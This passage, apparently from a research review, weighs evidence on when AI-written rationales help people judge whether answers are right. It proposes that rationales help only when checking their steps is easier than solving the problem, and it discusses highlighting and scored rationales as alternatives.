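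However, being able to check the steps can't be enough. Participants could have checked a claim about RAVEN shapes against the puzzle, but rationales did not significantly improve their accuracy. They could also have compared the explanations of a tutor's praise with the guidelines they had just learned. In Pafla and colleagues' study, the passage contained everything needed to check an answer, but ChatGPT's rationales did not help.

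The passages better fit a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which a rationale may help only if checking its steps is easier than solving the problem without it. Someone can find a title in a short passage in a few seconds, so a rationale saves almost no work. The decisive flaw in a logical argument is harder to find but easy to recognise once someone has pointed it out. The RAVEN result still doesn't fit well, unless translating a verbal rule back into shapes takes so much effort that people don't bother, as Cohen and colleagues' account of the difference would suggest.

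Even for logic questions, the evidence is mixed. Cohen and colleagues took the expert rationales in their experiment from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which also used logic questions. According to Mishra and colleagues, that study found that explanations made people accept both correct and incorrect advice. So the strongest support for the hypothesis comes from one group of 20 students who answered ten questions with unusually thorough explanations.

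The format of an explanation may matter less when the goal is to check an answer. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about documents and highlights the part relevant to the question and the place where it finds the answer. In its user study, people could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones with the highlights, and could usually find the right answer from the highlights alone. A reader can check such an answer by looking at one place on the page, so a rationale would add little.

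Another option is to do some of the checking for the reader. In a study by He and colleagues, people saw rationales for answers about pictures. Each rationale came with two scores, one for how well it matched the picture and one for how well it favoured the chosen answer over the alternatives. On A-OKVQA, showing the product of the two scores improved people's accuracy in judging the answers by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%, compared with rationales alone. It also made people slightly less likely to reject right answers. Random scores did less well, so the benefit came from the information in the scores, not just from seeing a number.

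A direct test of the hypothesis would keep the task, model and questions the same and vary only whether readers have what they need to check each step. The test could use the technique from *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which plants gaps, contradictions and invented details in chains of thought and varies how confident they sound, to see whether people's trust depends on the quality of the reasoning or its tone. If the hypothesis is right, readers who can check the steps should notice many more of the planted errors and be less affected by a confident tone.

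The hypothesis would also limit Herrewijnen and colleagues' condition to rationales that the reader can't check, such as those about car prices.
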